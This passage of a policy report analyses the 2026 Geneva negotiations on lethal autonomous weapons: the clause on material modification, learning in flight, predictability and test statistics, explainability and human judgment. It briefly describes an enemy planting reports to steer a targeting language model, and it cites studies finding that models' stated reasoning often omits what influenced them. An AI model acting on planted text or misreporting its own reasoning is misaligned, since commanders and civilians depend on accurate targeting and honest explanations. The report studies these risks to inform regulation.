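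In den Bosch changed how large a modification has to be. The December draft used "significantly", the 1 September version used "substantially", and on 3 September he replaced this with "material", which he considered less ambiguous. None of the three words sets a numerical threshold. "Material" could sensibly be read to mean that a change counts if it could have altered the commander's decision to launch.

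On this reading, the same change in a network can be material in one place and not in another. Suppose that learning in flight doubles the share of civilian vehicles that a recognizer mistakes for military ones, from 2% to 4%, while it still recognizes 95% of military vehicles. Among 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, the share of its matches that are wrong rises only to about 4%. Among 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, that share rises from about half to 67%. A developer would therefore have to know where the weapon would be used to certify in advance that such a change was too small to matter.

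The clause also doesn't distinguish changes that widen a mission from changes that narrow it. China's 2018 criterion did, since it referred to a device that expands its functions. Finland pointed out on 1 September that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point in an authorized operation. If a drone learns not to attack near buses, it has modified its mission, possibly to a material extent, and requiring permission first could lead to deaths. States could avoid this by requiring a person to authorize any expansion of the mission, while always allowing a weapon to do less than its crew authorized.

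### Türkiye's reading

On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated its understanding of paragraph 36(d) for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that the references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. In den Bosch agreed to have the statement recorded and no other delegation took the floor, but that does not make Türkiye's understanding the group's shared interpretation.

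Most of the statement is hard to dispute. If a crew authorizes a drone to search a valley, the drone does not modify its mission by flying around a hill. A rule that prohibited such detours would prohibit autonomous weapons altogether, which the clause plainly does not do.

Self-protection is more difficult. A drone can protect itself by diving behind a ridge or by attacking the gun that is shooting at it. If its crew authorized attacks only on tanks, attacking the gun adds a new type of target. Türkiye's wording would permit this only if the earlier authorization included such a response. A careful commander could include it, for example by allowing the drone to attack air-defense guns that fire on it in a certain area.

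But a state could also claim that a general authorization to "self-protect" was enough. The drone might then learn that certain things, such as people on rooftops or vans with antennas, tend to precede an attack on it, and treat them all as threats. The same problem would arise if a crew authorized "whatever changes the learning software makes", because they would have formally approved the modification without knowing what it would be. Advance authorization limits a weapon only if the person giving it can tell what it would allow the weapon to attack.

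### How a frozen weapon can adapt

A weapon can change its behavior during a mission while its weights stay exactly the same. Reinforcement learning produces what engineers call a policy, a network that turns sensor readings into actions. A simple policy looks only at the current reading. A policy with memory also keeps a list of numbers that summarizes what has happened so far, and updates it at every step:

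new memory = f(old memory, sensor reading, w)

action = g(new memory, w)

The weights, w, stay the same at every step, but the memory changes, so the policy can respond differently to the same sensor reading at noon and at one o'clock. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind and at OpenAI separately trained networks of this kind on many simple gambling games and then froze the weights. The networks had in effect learned how to learn. In a new game, they tried the options, stored what they learned in their memory, and shifted toward the options that paid better.

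Suppose a version of the classifier drone has such a memory. At launch, a certain model of truck scores 0.60, below the threshold of 0.9. Over the next hour, the drone sees three of these trucks driving beside tanks. When it meets a fourth, alone on a road, its memory raises the score to 0.92 and it attacks. If inspectors recover the drone and compare its weights with the copy on file, they will find no difference. Yet the people in the truck were in as much danger as they would have been from the field-learning drone, whose weights change.

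Language models adapt in a similar way. A language model's context is the text it has in front of it, including its instructions and any reports that arrive later. For example, a model in a command post might assign targets to munitions, with instructions to attack only armored vehicles. If it then receives a sensor report that the enemy has begun to move ammunition in white vans, it might add white vans to the list of targets without any change to its weights. If an officer wrote the report and meant it as a new order, a human has arguably authorized the change, but no one has authorized it if another machine generated the report or the enemy planted it.

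### Five kinds of change

The table shows how the clause applies to five kinds of change. It uses the wording delegations discussed in September and notes where the December wording makes a difference.

| Kind of change | What happens | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training before deployment | Developers set the weights before there is any mission | No |
| Periodic retraining | Engineers collect new data, retrain the network at base and load new weights between missions | Usually not; possibly if software retrains and installs the network with no person involved |
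| Online learning | The weights change during the mission | Yes, if the change materially alters the targets, area, duration or other limits; the December text names this case |
| Adaptation without weight changes | Memory or context changes during the mission | Probably, if the effect on those limits is material, but the text does not mention it |
| Coordination among several weapons | Weapons exchange information and reassign targets, areas or tasks | Possibly; it depends on whose parameters count |

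The clause does not cover training before deployment, because there are no mission parameters yet to modify. The classifier drone learns to recognize a tank during this training, and the maneuver drone learns to wait for a shift change, so most learned behavior in weapons falls outside the clause. Periodic retraining mostly falls outside it too, since people decide to load the new weights and the crew sets new parameters for the next flight. Whether the new version needs another legal review is a separate question. The deletion that Denmark welcomed may bring some automated retraining under the clause, because the clause no longer seems to apply only while the weapon is active.

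Coordination between weapons is harder to classify. Suppose a crew launches six armed drones and gives each its own sector of a valley. The enemy shoots down two, and the other four divide up the empty sectors. Each surviving drone now has a larger area than the crew gave it, but the group is still searching the same valley. The four drones have changed their parameters if each drone has its own, but not if the parameters belong to the group.

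Paragraph 25 supports treating the six drones as one system, because it covers combinations of weapons and other components. This is reasonable when the crew planned the mission for the group. But the December clause applied to modifications "by the system", and if each drone is a separate system, a drone whose sector was enlarged by its neighbor did not modify anything itself. The clause would cover this case if it required a person to have authorized the modification, whichever machine makes it.

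Weapons can also influence one another without reassigning anything. If one drone wrongly reports a farm truck as a rocket launcher and the others give weight to its report, their scores for similar trucks may rise. This is adaptation through context, which here comes from another weapon. Because no drone has a new sector or label, the crew might not notice that the group has begun to attack a type of vehicle it ignored at launch.

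### A narrow reading and a broad one

On a narrow reading, the clause regulates only weapons that rewrite their own limits in flight, which are uncommon, and does not regulate ordinary trained weapons. There are good arguments for this reading. Freezing the weights is already the practical choice for small drones, and Ukrainian developers update theirs by retraining. A narrow rule is also easy to check, since inspectors can compare a drone's weights before and after a flight. Israel and several other states saw the whole list of control measures as practical tools to use where appropriate, so they are unlikely to accept a broad reading of one item on it.

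On a broad reading, the clause limits what the weapon may do, however its behavior changes. The wording favors this reading because the clause refers to "mission parameters" rather than weights or software, and even the December text offered machine learning only as an example. The ICRC told the group on 1 September that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and that the measure on mission parameters was one way to implement that control. The effects on people near the target are the same whether the drone's weights or its memory changed.

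The broad reading is better, but it requires inspecting more than the weapon's weights, since comparing weights would miss the drone with a memory. Testers would need to save the weapon's complete state at several points in a trial flight, including its memory and any text in its context, and show each saved version the same pictures. If the version from the second hour attacks trucks that the version at launch ignored, the target types have changed in practice, even though the label is still "tank". This test can show that a weapon's targets drift, but it cannot cover everything the weapon might see in a real mission.

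Even on the broad reading, the clause applies only when something changes. Suppose a weapon with a frozen classifier and no memory flies into an unfamiliar valley and mistakes tractors for tanks. It would have made the same mistake at launch if given the same images, so it has broken the limit its crew set without modifying it. Calling every such error a modification would stretch the word too far. Other provisions, such as the one on anticipating a weapon's effects, have to cover these errors.

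The maneuver drone can stay outside the clause without making any error. If its crew authorizes it to attack a radar at any time in a two-hour period, it may wait 90 minutes for the change of shift and strike when twice as many people are standing nearby. The crew approved the target, the area and the time. A shorter period could have prevented the wait, but the crew would have had no reason to set one unless someone had discovered this behavior in testing and told them.

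## How predictable must a trained weapon be, and can tests show it?

A trained weapon must be predictable enough for the people who launch it to judge beforehand what harm the attack is likely to cause. Existing law requires that judgment but doesn't specify how predictable the weapon must be in numerical terms. In September 2026, states argued for a week over wording that would have made the requirement explicit. Tests can provide part of the evidence for the judgment. Three hundred flights without a failure are good evidence that a weapon fails less than 1% of the time, but only in conditions like those of the tests, which are hard to ensure in war.

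### Four terms

The Geneva drafts of 2026 used the words predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University on 3 September defined predictability as the ability to anticipate a weapon's outputs, behavior and performance in foreseeable conditions, and reliability as the probability that it works correctly. The speaker said explainability means that people can understand the weapon's behavior, and traceability means recording and keeping enough information to reconstruct that behavior.

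A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, and vice versa, though people often treat the two properties as the same. The maneuver drone might destroy its target radar in 99 flights out of 100 but approach from an unexpected direction every time, which would make it reliable but hard to predict. If the classifier drone never recognizes a tank under a white tarpaulin, it is unreliable against such tanks but predictable, and a crew that knows about the fault can plan around it.

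A system can also be traceable without being explainable. If the classifier drone attacks a bus, investigators can learn from a good recording which software version the drone carried, what its camera saw and that the bus scored 0.93, but not why it got that score.

### Predicting the machine and predicting the attack

A commander can know exactly what a weapon will do and still misjudge the effects of the attack. The radar-homing munition will dive on the first transmitter that matches its library, but a commander who doesn't know that a field hospital has moved in beside the radar won't foresee the harm to its patients. It is also possible to anticipate an attack's effects without knowing exactly what the weapon will do. Gunners can't say where a particular shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter, so they can estimate the danger to a village a kilometer away. Similarly,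 even if nobody can predict the maneuver drone's path, the effects of its attack are easy to anticipate if the radar stands alone in an empty desert.

The duties of distinction and proportionality concern whom and what an attack harms. Requiring people to predict a weapon's every movement would exclude weapons that a crew could use safely. A rule based only on the machine's behavior would allow some weapons that are dangerous in a particular place.

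Freezing a network's weights does not make a weapon predictable. A frozen network returns the same score for the same picture, but it almost never receives the same picture twice. Even a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, and a test set of a million pictures covers almost none of them. Pictures that look alike usually get similar scores, but a small difference can be enough to set off an attack. If the threshold is 0.9, a truck might score 0.88 in one frame and then set off an attack by scoring 0.93 in the next, after a shadow crosses its roof.

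Programmed weapons also receive inputs that nobody tested, but someone who reads the program can predict the response. If a gun's rule is to fire at anything approaching faster than 300 meters per second, it will fire at an object approaching at 412. To find out how a trained network will respond to a picture, someone has to run the picture through it, and that can't be done in advance because the drone doesn't take the picture until it arrives.

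Small differences can also build up during a flight, because each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. A gust that pushes the maneuver drone two meters sideways may send it behind a different ridge and delay its attack by ten minutes. Its developers could not have told the crew when the attack would come, even though they could replay the recording afterwards and get identical decisions every time.

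### The dispute of September 2026

In December 2025, the draft by the GGE on LAWS contained none of the four terms. It only called on states to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understood the capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects of LAWS. By July, paragraph 39(c) of the draft contained all four. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed this paragraph among the elements that states had to keep, because it helped implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

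In den Bosch revised the clause in August. He removed the word "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous, and he extended the requirement from the weapon's operation to its effects. On the morning of 2 September he asked delegations to look for compromises instead of arguing over whether to delete the clause, according to the United Nations transcript.

Russia replied that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but said it would have difficulty agreeing to a text that mentioned them without defining them.

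Pakistan then explained that commanders can judge an attack's effects in advance only if they can anticipate the weapon's behavior (predictability), and that this judgment is useful only if the weapon behaves consistently (reliability). After the attack, states have to investigate and hold individuals accountable, and Pakistan argued that they cannot do so unless traceability and explainability were built in from the start. Brazil divided the terms in the same way, and the ICRC called them "bridging concepts" for complying with the law.

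Few delegations rejected all four terms outright:

- India and the United Arab Emirates could work with "predictable" and "reliable". India had reservations about the other two because they were not terms of IHL and it was unclear what they would require of a weapon's designers.
- Israel proposed that the weapon's functions operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner", without any reference to explaining or tracing them.
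- China wanted to delete every term except "reliable", so as not to interfere in states' domestic affairs.
- The United States said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed testing to assess reliability, tied to the rules on attacks.

If reliability were the only requirement kept, the maneuver drone that destroys its radar 99 times out of 100 would pass, even if its crew had no idea when it would attack or who would be nearby.

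Türkiye objected to the loss of "adequately", saying that absolute predictability is "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". France made a similar point about explainability. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently" that afternoon. Australia's version was the most useful because it said what the standard was for: the weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and ensure compliance with IHL. "Adequately" is vague by itself, but it becomes fairly definite when a commander asks whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough for a particular attack, such as one on a radar next to a village.

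The British delegation also partly supported Russia's complaint. It pointed out that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Pakistan and the chair had connected the term with accountability. The two ideas are related, since investigators need the system's records to find the person, but delegations had been defending and attacking the word while understanding it differently.

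The draft of 3 September restored "adequately", but only before "reliable", and dropped "explainable". The United States said it would prefer to delete the whole clause, and Israel agreed. Pakistan regretted the removal of "explainable" and said that it was "not seeking absolute predictability". Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also defended the remaining wording. In den Bosch set the clause aside for further work.

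Delegations adopted the report the following night. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removed the references to all four terms. The organization campaigns for a treaty, and its account is the main evidence for the deletion, but other statements are consistent with it. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented the report a week later and mentioned only a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

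If the deletion is as Human Rights Watch describes it, the requirement to understand a weapon still partly covers predictability, because a crew can hardly understand the weapon's effects in different circumstances without being able to predict them roughly. No similar requirement covers traceability, so a government could meet that requirement before using the weapon and still keep no record of what the weapon did.

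### The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate

A separate paragraph in the drafts, numbered 32 from July onward, would have prohibited the use of LAWS when the effects of an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" to the extent IHL requires. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, but the word "anticipated" is new.

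On 2 September, the United States called the paragraph unclear and duplicative. It could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting but would not accept a new prohibition on something that existing prohibitions covered. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" because it thought the word created a new legal standard that would be impossible to meet. These objections conflict, since a paragraph that added a requirement would not be a duplicate. Austria saw no new requirement and found the concerns hard to understand, since the paragraph had long been in the text without challenge.

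It is unclear whether the ban survived. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 on 3 September, but number 37 in the United Nations transcript of Türkiye's statement the next evening. The characterization was still number 25, so the chair must have dropped or merged a paragraph between those two. The ban is an obvious candidate because the United States had said on 3 September that it overlapped with its neighbors. Türkiye still referred to a paragraph 32 worded with "must", but that could have been either the ban or the rule against attacking civilians, which had been number 33.

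Without the paragraph, the general law would still forbid a commander to launch a weapon whose effects nobody can limit, but there would no longer be a clear statement that a commander with no basis for expecting a particular result must not launch. The ICRC wants a future treaty to go further and prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons themselves.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose that testers fly the classifier drone n times under realistic conditions, with civilian vehicles in view, and it never attacks one. Its failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a run became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

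(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound. If the drone failed in 1% of flights, 300 flights in a row without a failure would happen about one time in 20, so a tester who sees 300 can reasonably conclude that the rate is below 1%.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Failures this would still allow in 10,000 attacks |
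|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| 300 | Below about 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000 | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 |

Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 475 trials if there is one failure and about 630 if there are two.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Weapons testers look for much more common failures, but each trial can destroy a drone, and few armies would be willing to lose 3,000 drones in a test.

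The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred video frames of one tractor on one afternoon amount to little more than one trial, because a network that gets the first frame right will probably get the rest right. The trials also have to give the drone a chance to fail. Three hundred flights over a range that contains only tanks do not test how it responds to tractors.

Developers can also mislead themselves by testing several versions and keeping the best. Suppose they train 20 networks, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and run each through 300 trials. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. If the developers keep that network and report only its record, they will claim a failure rate below 1% for a weapon no better than the other 19. Running fresh trials on the chosen version would prevent this mistake. Retraining also calls for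 fresh trials, because the earlier ones tested the network with its old weights.

### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The 3 ÷ n bound applies to conditions that the trials represent. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 0.1% of flights in clear air and 20% of flights in smoke, and the testers fly only in clear air. Their results will suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000. If a tenth of the flights in combat take place in smoke, the true rate is

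0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

or about 20 times what the tests indicated. More flights in clear air would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number.

They could test each combination of conditions separately, but five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, three times of day and five kinds of camouflage make 300 combinations. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" in each would take 90,000 trials without a failure. Testers can run far fewer trials by concentrating on the combinations that seem most dangerous, but they then rely on their own guesses about what makes the network fail.

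Unlike smoke or bad weather, an enemy can study a drone and deliberately exploit its weaknesses. A weakness that appears by chance in one flight out of 100,000 will almost certainly go undetected in a test program of 3,000 flights. But an enemy who finds it, perhaps by examining a captured drone, can trigger it in every flight. The average failure rate from before the war is then nearly useless for predicting failures during it.

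Teams can find some of these weaknesses first by deliberately attacking their own system. The formula doesn't apply to their results, because they choose each trial based on the last one, and a team that finds nothing may not have thought of the right attack. The testing is still worthwhile, because a commander has more reason to trust a drone that withstood a month of determined attempts to deceive it than one with a longer record of routine flights.

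### What simulation and limits on use can restore

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A developer can run 3,000 approaches through smoke overnight without losing a drone, and can repeat a failed approach with a single detail changed. But the resulting bound applies only to the drone's failure rate in the simulator. If the simulated smoke is thinner than real smoke, or the simulated tractors are always clean, even a million runs without a failure would not establish how often the drone fails in real conditions.

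The delegations in Geneva recognized this problem but disagreed about how to solve it. In den Bosch said he had adjusted the wording over time so that testing would mean simulations and battlefields would not be used for tests. Brazil shared that concern. Ireland warned that purely virtual simulations would not be enough, and Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The ICRC suggested simulations representative of the expected environment "to the extent feasible".

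Between simulation and combat, developers can fly real drones over a range with real vehicles, smoke and jamming. Even 100 such flights can show whether the simulator is accurate, if the developers record its prediction for each flight beforehand. If it predicts 15 failures in smoke and 14 occur, its other results deserve some trust, but not if 40 occur. A simulator is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out, since a single simulated failure that recurs on the range is solid evidence of a real problem.

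A commander can limit a weapon to conditions in which people have tested it, rather than have it tested in every condition it might meet. For example, the commander could allow a drone with a good record over open desert in daylight to fly in those conditions for 20 minutes, but not over a town at dusk. The December draft recommended such limits as a way to anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

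Tight limits also reduce the harm from whatever error rate remains. Suppose tests support a false-alarm rate below 1% for each civilian vehicle the drone sees. The expected number of false alarms is then below 0.1 if the drone sees ten such vehicles, and below ten if it sees 1,000. A drone with one warhead can attack only one vehicle, however badly its network performs.

An engineer can write many of these limits as ordinary rules outside the network. Whatever the network has learned, a person can read and check a line of code that disarms the warhead beyond certain coordinates or after 20 minutes. But the rule can fail if the information it depends on is wrong or missing. A timer is hard to interfere with, but jamming can disrupt satellite navigation, and the rule can't enforce a boundary without the drone's correct position. Limits also don't protect people inside them. If a family drives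 into the permitted square of desert during those 20 minutes, its safety depends on the network again.

### What explanation methods can show

Developers have to infer a network's behavior from thousands of trials because they cannot read the rule it follows from its weights. Research on explaining networks has made progress on this problem, but as of 2025 it was far from replacing tests.

Many methods for image recognition mark the parts of a picture that most affected a score. These highlights can expose a crude mistake, such as relying on the snow behind the wolves, but they can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same highlights. Those methods were largely outlining the edges in the picture, so they could have highlighted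 a tank's turret whatever the network had learned. Other methods passed the check. Even a sound highlight explains only one score for one picture, so the network would still need to be tested in new terrain.

More recent work tries to trace the steps inside a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models produced its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

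The mismatch matters when a language model assigns targets from a command post, because officers may accept its stated reasons as the explanation for its choices. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested for the mismatch more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the exact rates will be different for newer ones. An officer should still check a model's stated reasons against the evidence.

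In September 2026, France told the GGE that total explainability of weapons that use machine learning might not always be possible or necessary. That seems right. Explanation methods are good for finding faults before deployment and for investigating a strike afterwards, and Italy added that understanding how a system reaches its outcome helps people identify bias. But these methods can't certify that a network has no faults beyond those they reveal.

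Traceability is much easier to achieve, at least in principle. A drone can store its software version, pictures, scores and the contents of any memory even if nobody understands how its network works. But an explosive drone destroys its own recorder, and jamming may stop it from sending the data first. States could at least require the launching unit to keep the software version, the settings and the test record, and the drone to transmit its last pictures whenever it has a link.

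### How much anticipation the law requires

Israel argued that IHL requires commanders to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm to civilians, using the information reasonably available before the attack. Unexpected events are common in battle and do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. Another delegation told the group that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript.

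This is correct, and it would be strange to require perfect predictability of trained weapons when artillery and human pilots have never had it. A commander who launches a well-tested drone at a radar in the desert has not broken the law just because a lost truck drives up at the last moment. But nobody in the September debate seems to have asked for perfect prediction, and Pakistan explicitly said it was not asking for it. It is harder to say what makes an expectation about a trained weapon reasonable.

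A commander's expectations of a familiar weapon rest on long experience and a design that engineers can read, but expectations of a newly trained network rest mostly on its test record and can be no better than the tests. A commander who knows that all 300 failure-free flights took place in clear air has good reason to expect a failure rate below 1% in clear air, but almost no basis for predicting how the system will perform in smoke. Switzerland asked on 3 September how a state could comply with IHL, for example in assessing collateral damage, if it could not predict and anticipate a system's effects, and the law's tolerance of surprises does not answer that question.

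Under the duty to take feasible precautions, "information reasonably available" can include what further testing would have revealed. If a few more weeks of trials would have shown that a drone confuses buses with rocket launchers in smoke, that knowledge was reasonably available to the state, even if the lieutenant who launched the drone never had it. A careless reading of the phrase would make it easier for commanders to act lawfully when their government tests its drones badly, because they would have less information to consider.

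Commanders can meet this standard without understanding neural networks. They need a short record of which version of the weapon the testers used, in what conditions, how many times and with what failures, and they need to compare that record with their mission. If the mission falls outside the tested conditions, they can narrow it to fit or choose another weapon.

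## Where does human judgment sit when behavior is set in training?

Several groups of people make judgments about a trained weapon, often years apart. Engineers and annotators decide what the weapon will treat as a tank and how high a score must be before it attacks. A commander later decides to send it to a particular valley one morning. International humanitarian law requires a judgment about that specific attack, which only someone who knows the valley can make. But the earlier choices also partly determine whom the attack kills, though the standards that states debated in Geneva in 2026 mostly concern the commander.

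### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Campaigners and many governments began with "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organization Article 36 popularized in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who presses a button without knowing what will follow. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that without such control, nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon.

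The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "control". A person can exercise judgment over a weapon that nobody can influence after launch, whereas "control" suggests that the weapon must respond to the person's decisions. The appropriate level varies. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

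The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgment wherever it matters, that no single threshold could suit every weapon and mission, and that a fixed standard would restrict its forces when they face enemies who ignore it. These are good arguments against requiring a set amount of supervision, but they are weaker against the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. That draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also let the amount vary, so the actual disagreement was over the word "control".

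More than 70 states supported a binding standard in March, using either "human judgment and control" or "meaningful human control", the Lieber Institute reports. Belgium later reminded the group that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for countries that had wanted the word "meaningful". On 1 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put "control and human judgment" on the screen as a further compromise.

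Israel welcomed the new order because it feared that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, would suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. According to the United Nations transcript, it said people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, because armed forces rely on many kinds of control and a person acting at one moment is only one of them.

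Norway was very skeptical of the reversal because it considered the old phrase already a major concession. Pakistan objected to the new grammar, in which "human" describes only the judgment. This could suggest that a machine might control itself, a plausible reading given that Finland spoke in the same debate of a weapon's "self-control" in aborting an attack. Sri Lanka wanted judgment to come first so that control would remain a way of enforcing legal and moral reasoning. China also preferred the old order, though it considered judgment to be part of control.

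Greece thought the word order of "control and human judgment" was no longer a problem because the next sentence of the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. The order matters little as long as that sentence is there. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption that it requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them. Türkiye stated before the adoption that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Australia had likewise called control and human judgment a means of complying with the law rather than a separate obligation.

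### Control over the machine or over its effects

Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore answered that in air defense, incoming missiles can arrive within seconds, which leaves a person no time to intervene meaningfully, and that constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

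The ICRC avoids this difficulty by asking for control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not always require direct control over the weapon. Singapore's air-defense system can meet that standard because its commander can clear the airspace of civilian traffic, limit the sector in which the system fires and switch it off when the threat has passed. These measures let people decide what the system is likely to hit without having to approve each shot.

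A trained weapon such as the classifier drone can meet the standard in the same way over empty desert. But over farmland at harvest time, its effects depend on how the network scores tractors, so the commander can't control those effects without knowing something about the scoring.

Britain separates the legal judgment from the measures that implement it. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people must judge the expected harm and the anticipated military advantage. They then implement that judgment by setting limits on the weapon and on where and how they use it. This distinction is useful for thinking about a timer or a boundary that a crew sets for one flight. It fits training less well because the network's weights existed for months or years before the commander made the judgment they are supposed to implement.

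Under the draft of 1 September, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh worried that this would let human involvement become remote or procedural, and Nigeria worried that it would permit nominal involvement. Their concern is especially serious for trained weapons, because an annotator who drew boxes around tanks five years ago has indirectly influenced an attack today. If that influence counted as control, every trained weapon would automatically meet the requirement.

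States also disagreed about whether the practical measures, such as limits on duration and area, were obligatory. Israel wanted to say that control "can include, where appropriate" these measures. Pakistan did not want governments to be able to choose among them at their convenience, and Sri Lanka warned that armies could cite the operational context to lower the level of control. The ICRC pointed out that the measures contained no numbers, such as a maximum area, and so already left room for different weapons. The ICRC had the better argument, because a commander who limits neither the area nor the duration nor the types of target has very little control over the weapon's effects.

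### The choices that shape a trained weapon

By the time a commander receives a trained weapon, other people have made most of the choices that determine its behavior. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | Who usually makes it, and when | What it affects | Is it a judgment about a particular attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers, months or years before | Which vehicles, seasons and landscapes the network has seen | No |
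| Labels | Annotators following written instructions, at about the same time | What counts as a "tank" or a "military vehicle" | No |
| Reward | Developers of weapons trained by trial and error | What the weapon will give up to gain something else | No |
| Attack threshold | Developers or the buyer, sometimes the crew | How many wrong attacks to risk in order to miss fewer targets | Only if someone sets it for the mission |
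| Acceptance test | Procurement officials, before delivery | Which error rates the military will tolerate | No |
| Target type, place and time | The commander, hours or minutes before | Which people and objects the weapon will meet | Yes |

Some of the choices in the upper rows are technical, such as how many pictures to collect. Others involve the same considerations as a legal judgment, although no attack is in prospect. Suppose that V is the value of hitting a military vehicle, H is the harm of hitting a civilian one, and p is the chance that the vehicle in view is military. On average an attack does more good than harm if

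p × V > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (H + V)

If the network's scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense when a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target. Setting the threshold therefore involves a value judgment, though the engineer who typed 0.9 may only have wanted good test results. This weighing is not a legal test, since the law deals separately with doubt about a target's identity and with harm to bystanders. A commander might reasonably weigh the two mistakes differently for a rocket launcher about to fire on a city than for a tank parked far from the front, but a fixed threshold applies the same weighting to both.

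A reward can set the weight of civilian lives more directly. Suppose the maneuver drone's developers give it 100 points for destroying a radar and subtract half a point for every minute it waits. If it attacks at once, it has a 60% chance of success and earns 60 points on average. If it waits 30 minutes for the change of shift, its chance rises to 90% and it earns 90 − 15 = 75 points on average, so training will favor waiting.

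Now suppose that four civilians are normally near the radar, that eight are there during the change of shift, and that the developers subtract ten points for each civilian nearby when the drone attacks. Attacking at once earns 60 − 40 = 20 points, while waiting earns 75 − 80 = −5, so training favors attacking at once. The penalty makes the drone less dangerous, but it also fixes the value of one radar at ten civilians. The law requires people to weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage they anticipate from each attack, and developers can't tell from a simulator whether the radar will be protecting a busy airfield or an abandoned depot. Leaving civilians out of the reward doesn't solve the problem, because it gives them a weight of zero.

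Labels come closest to settling a legal question in advance, at least for some targets. A tank is a military objective by nature, so an annotator who correctly labels a picture "tank" has identified a kind of object that will normally still be a lawful target years later. The ICRC's August working paper contrasted such objects with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and a training picture can't show who will be on board on the day of an attack.

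The ICRC wanted states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, as earlier drafts had done. It argued that such objects are much less likely to have regained civilian protection by the time of the strike. For trained weapons, the restriction would also help by limiting them to targets, such as tanks, for which people can settle part of the legal question with a label made in advance. The commander would still have to consider who was near the target.

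### The loss of "design and development"

A clause in the December draft applied its rules to these earlier choices by requiring states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of LAWS. Another clause called for human judgment and control across a weapon's life cycle, and a third called for measures against bias in data sets.

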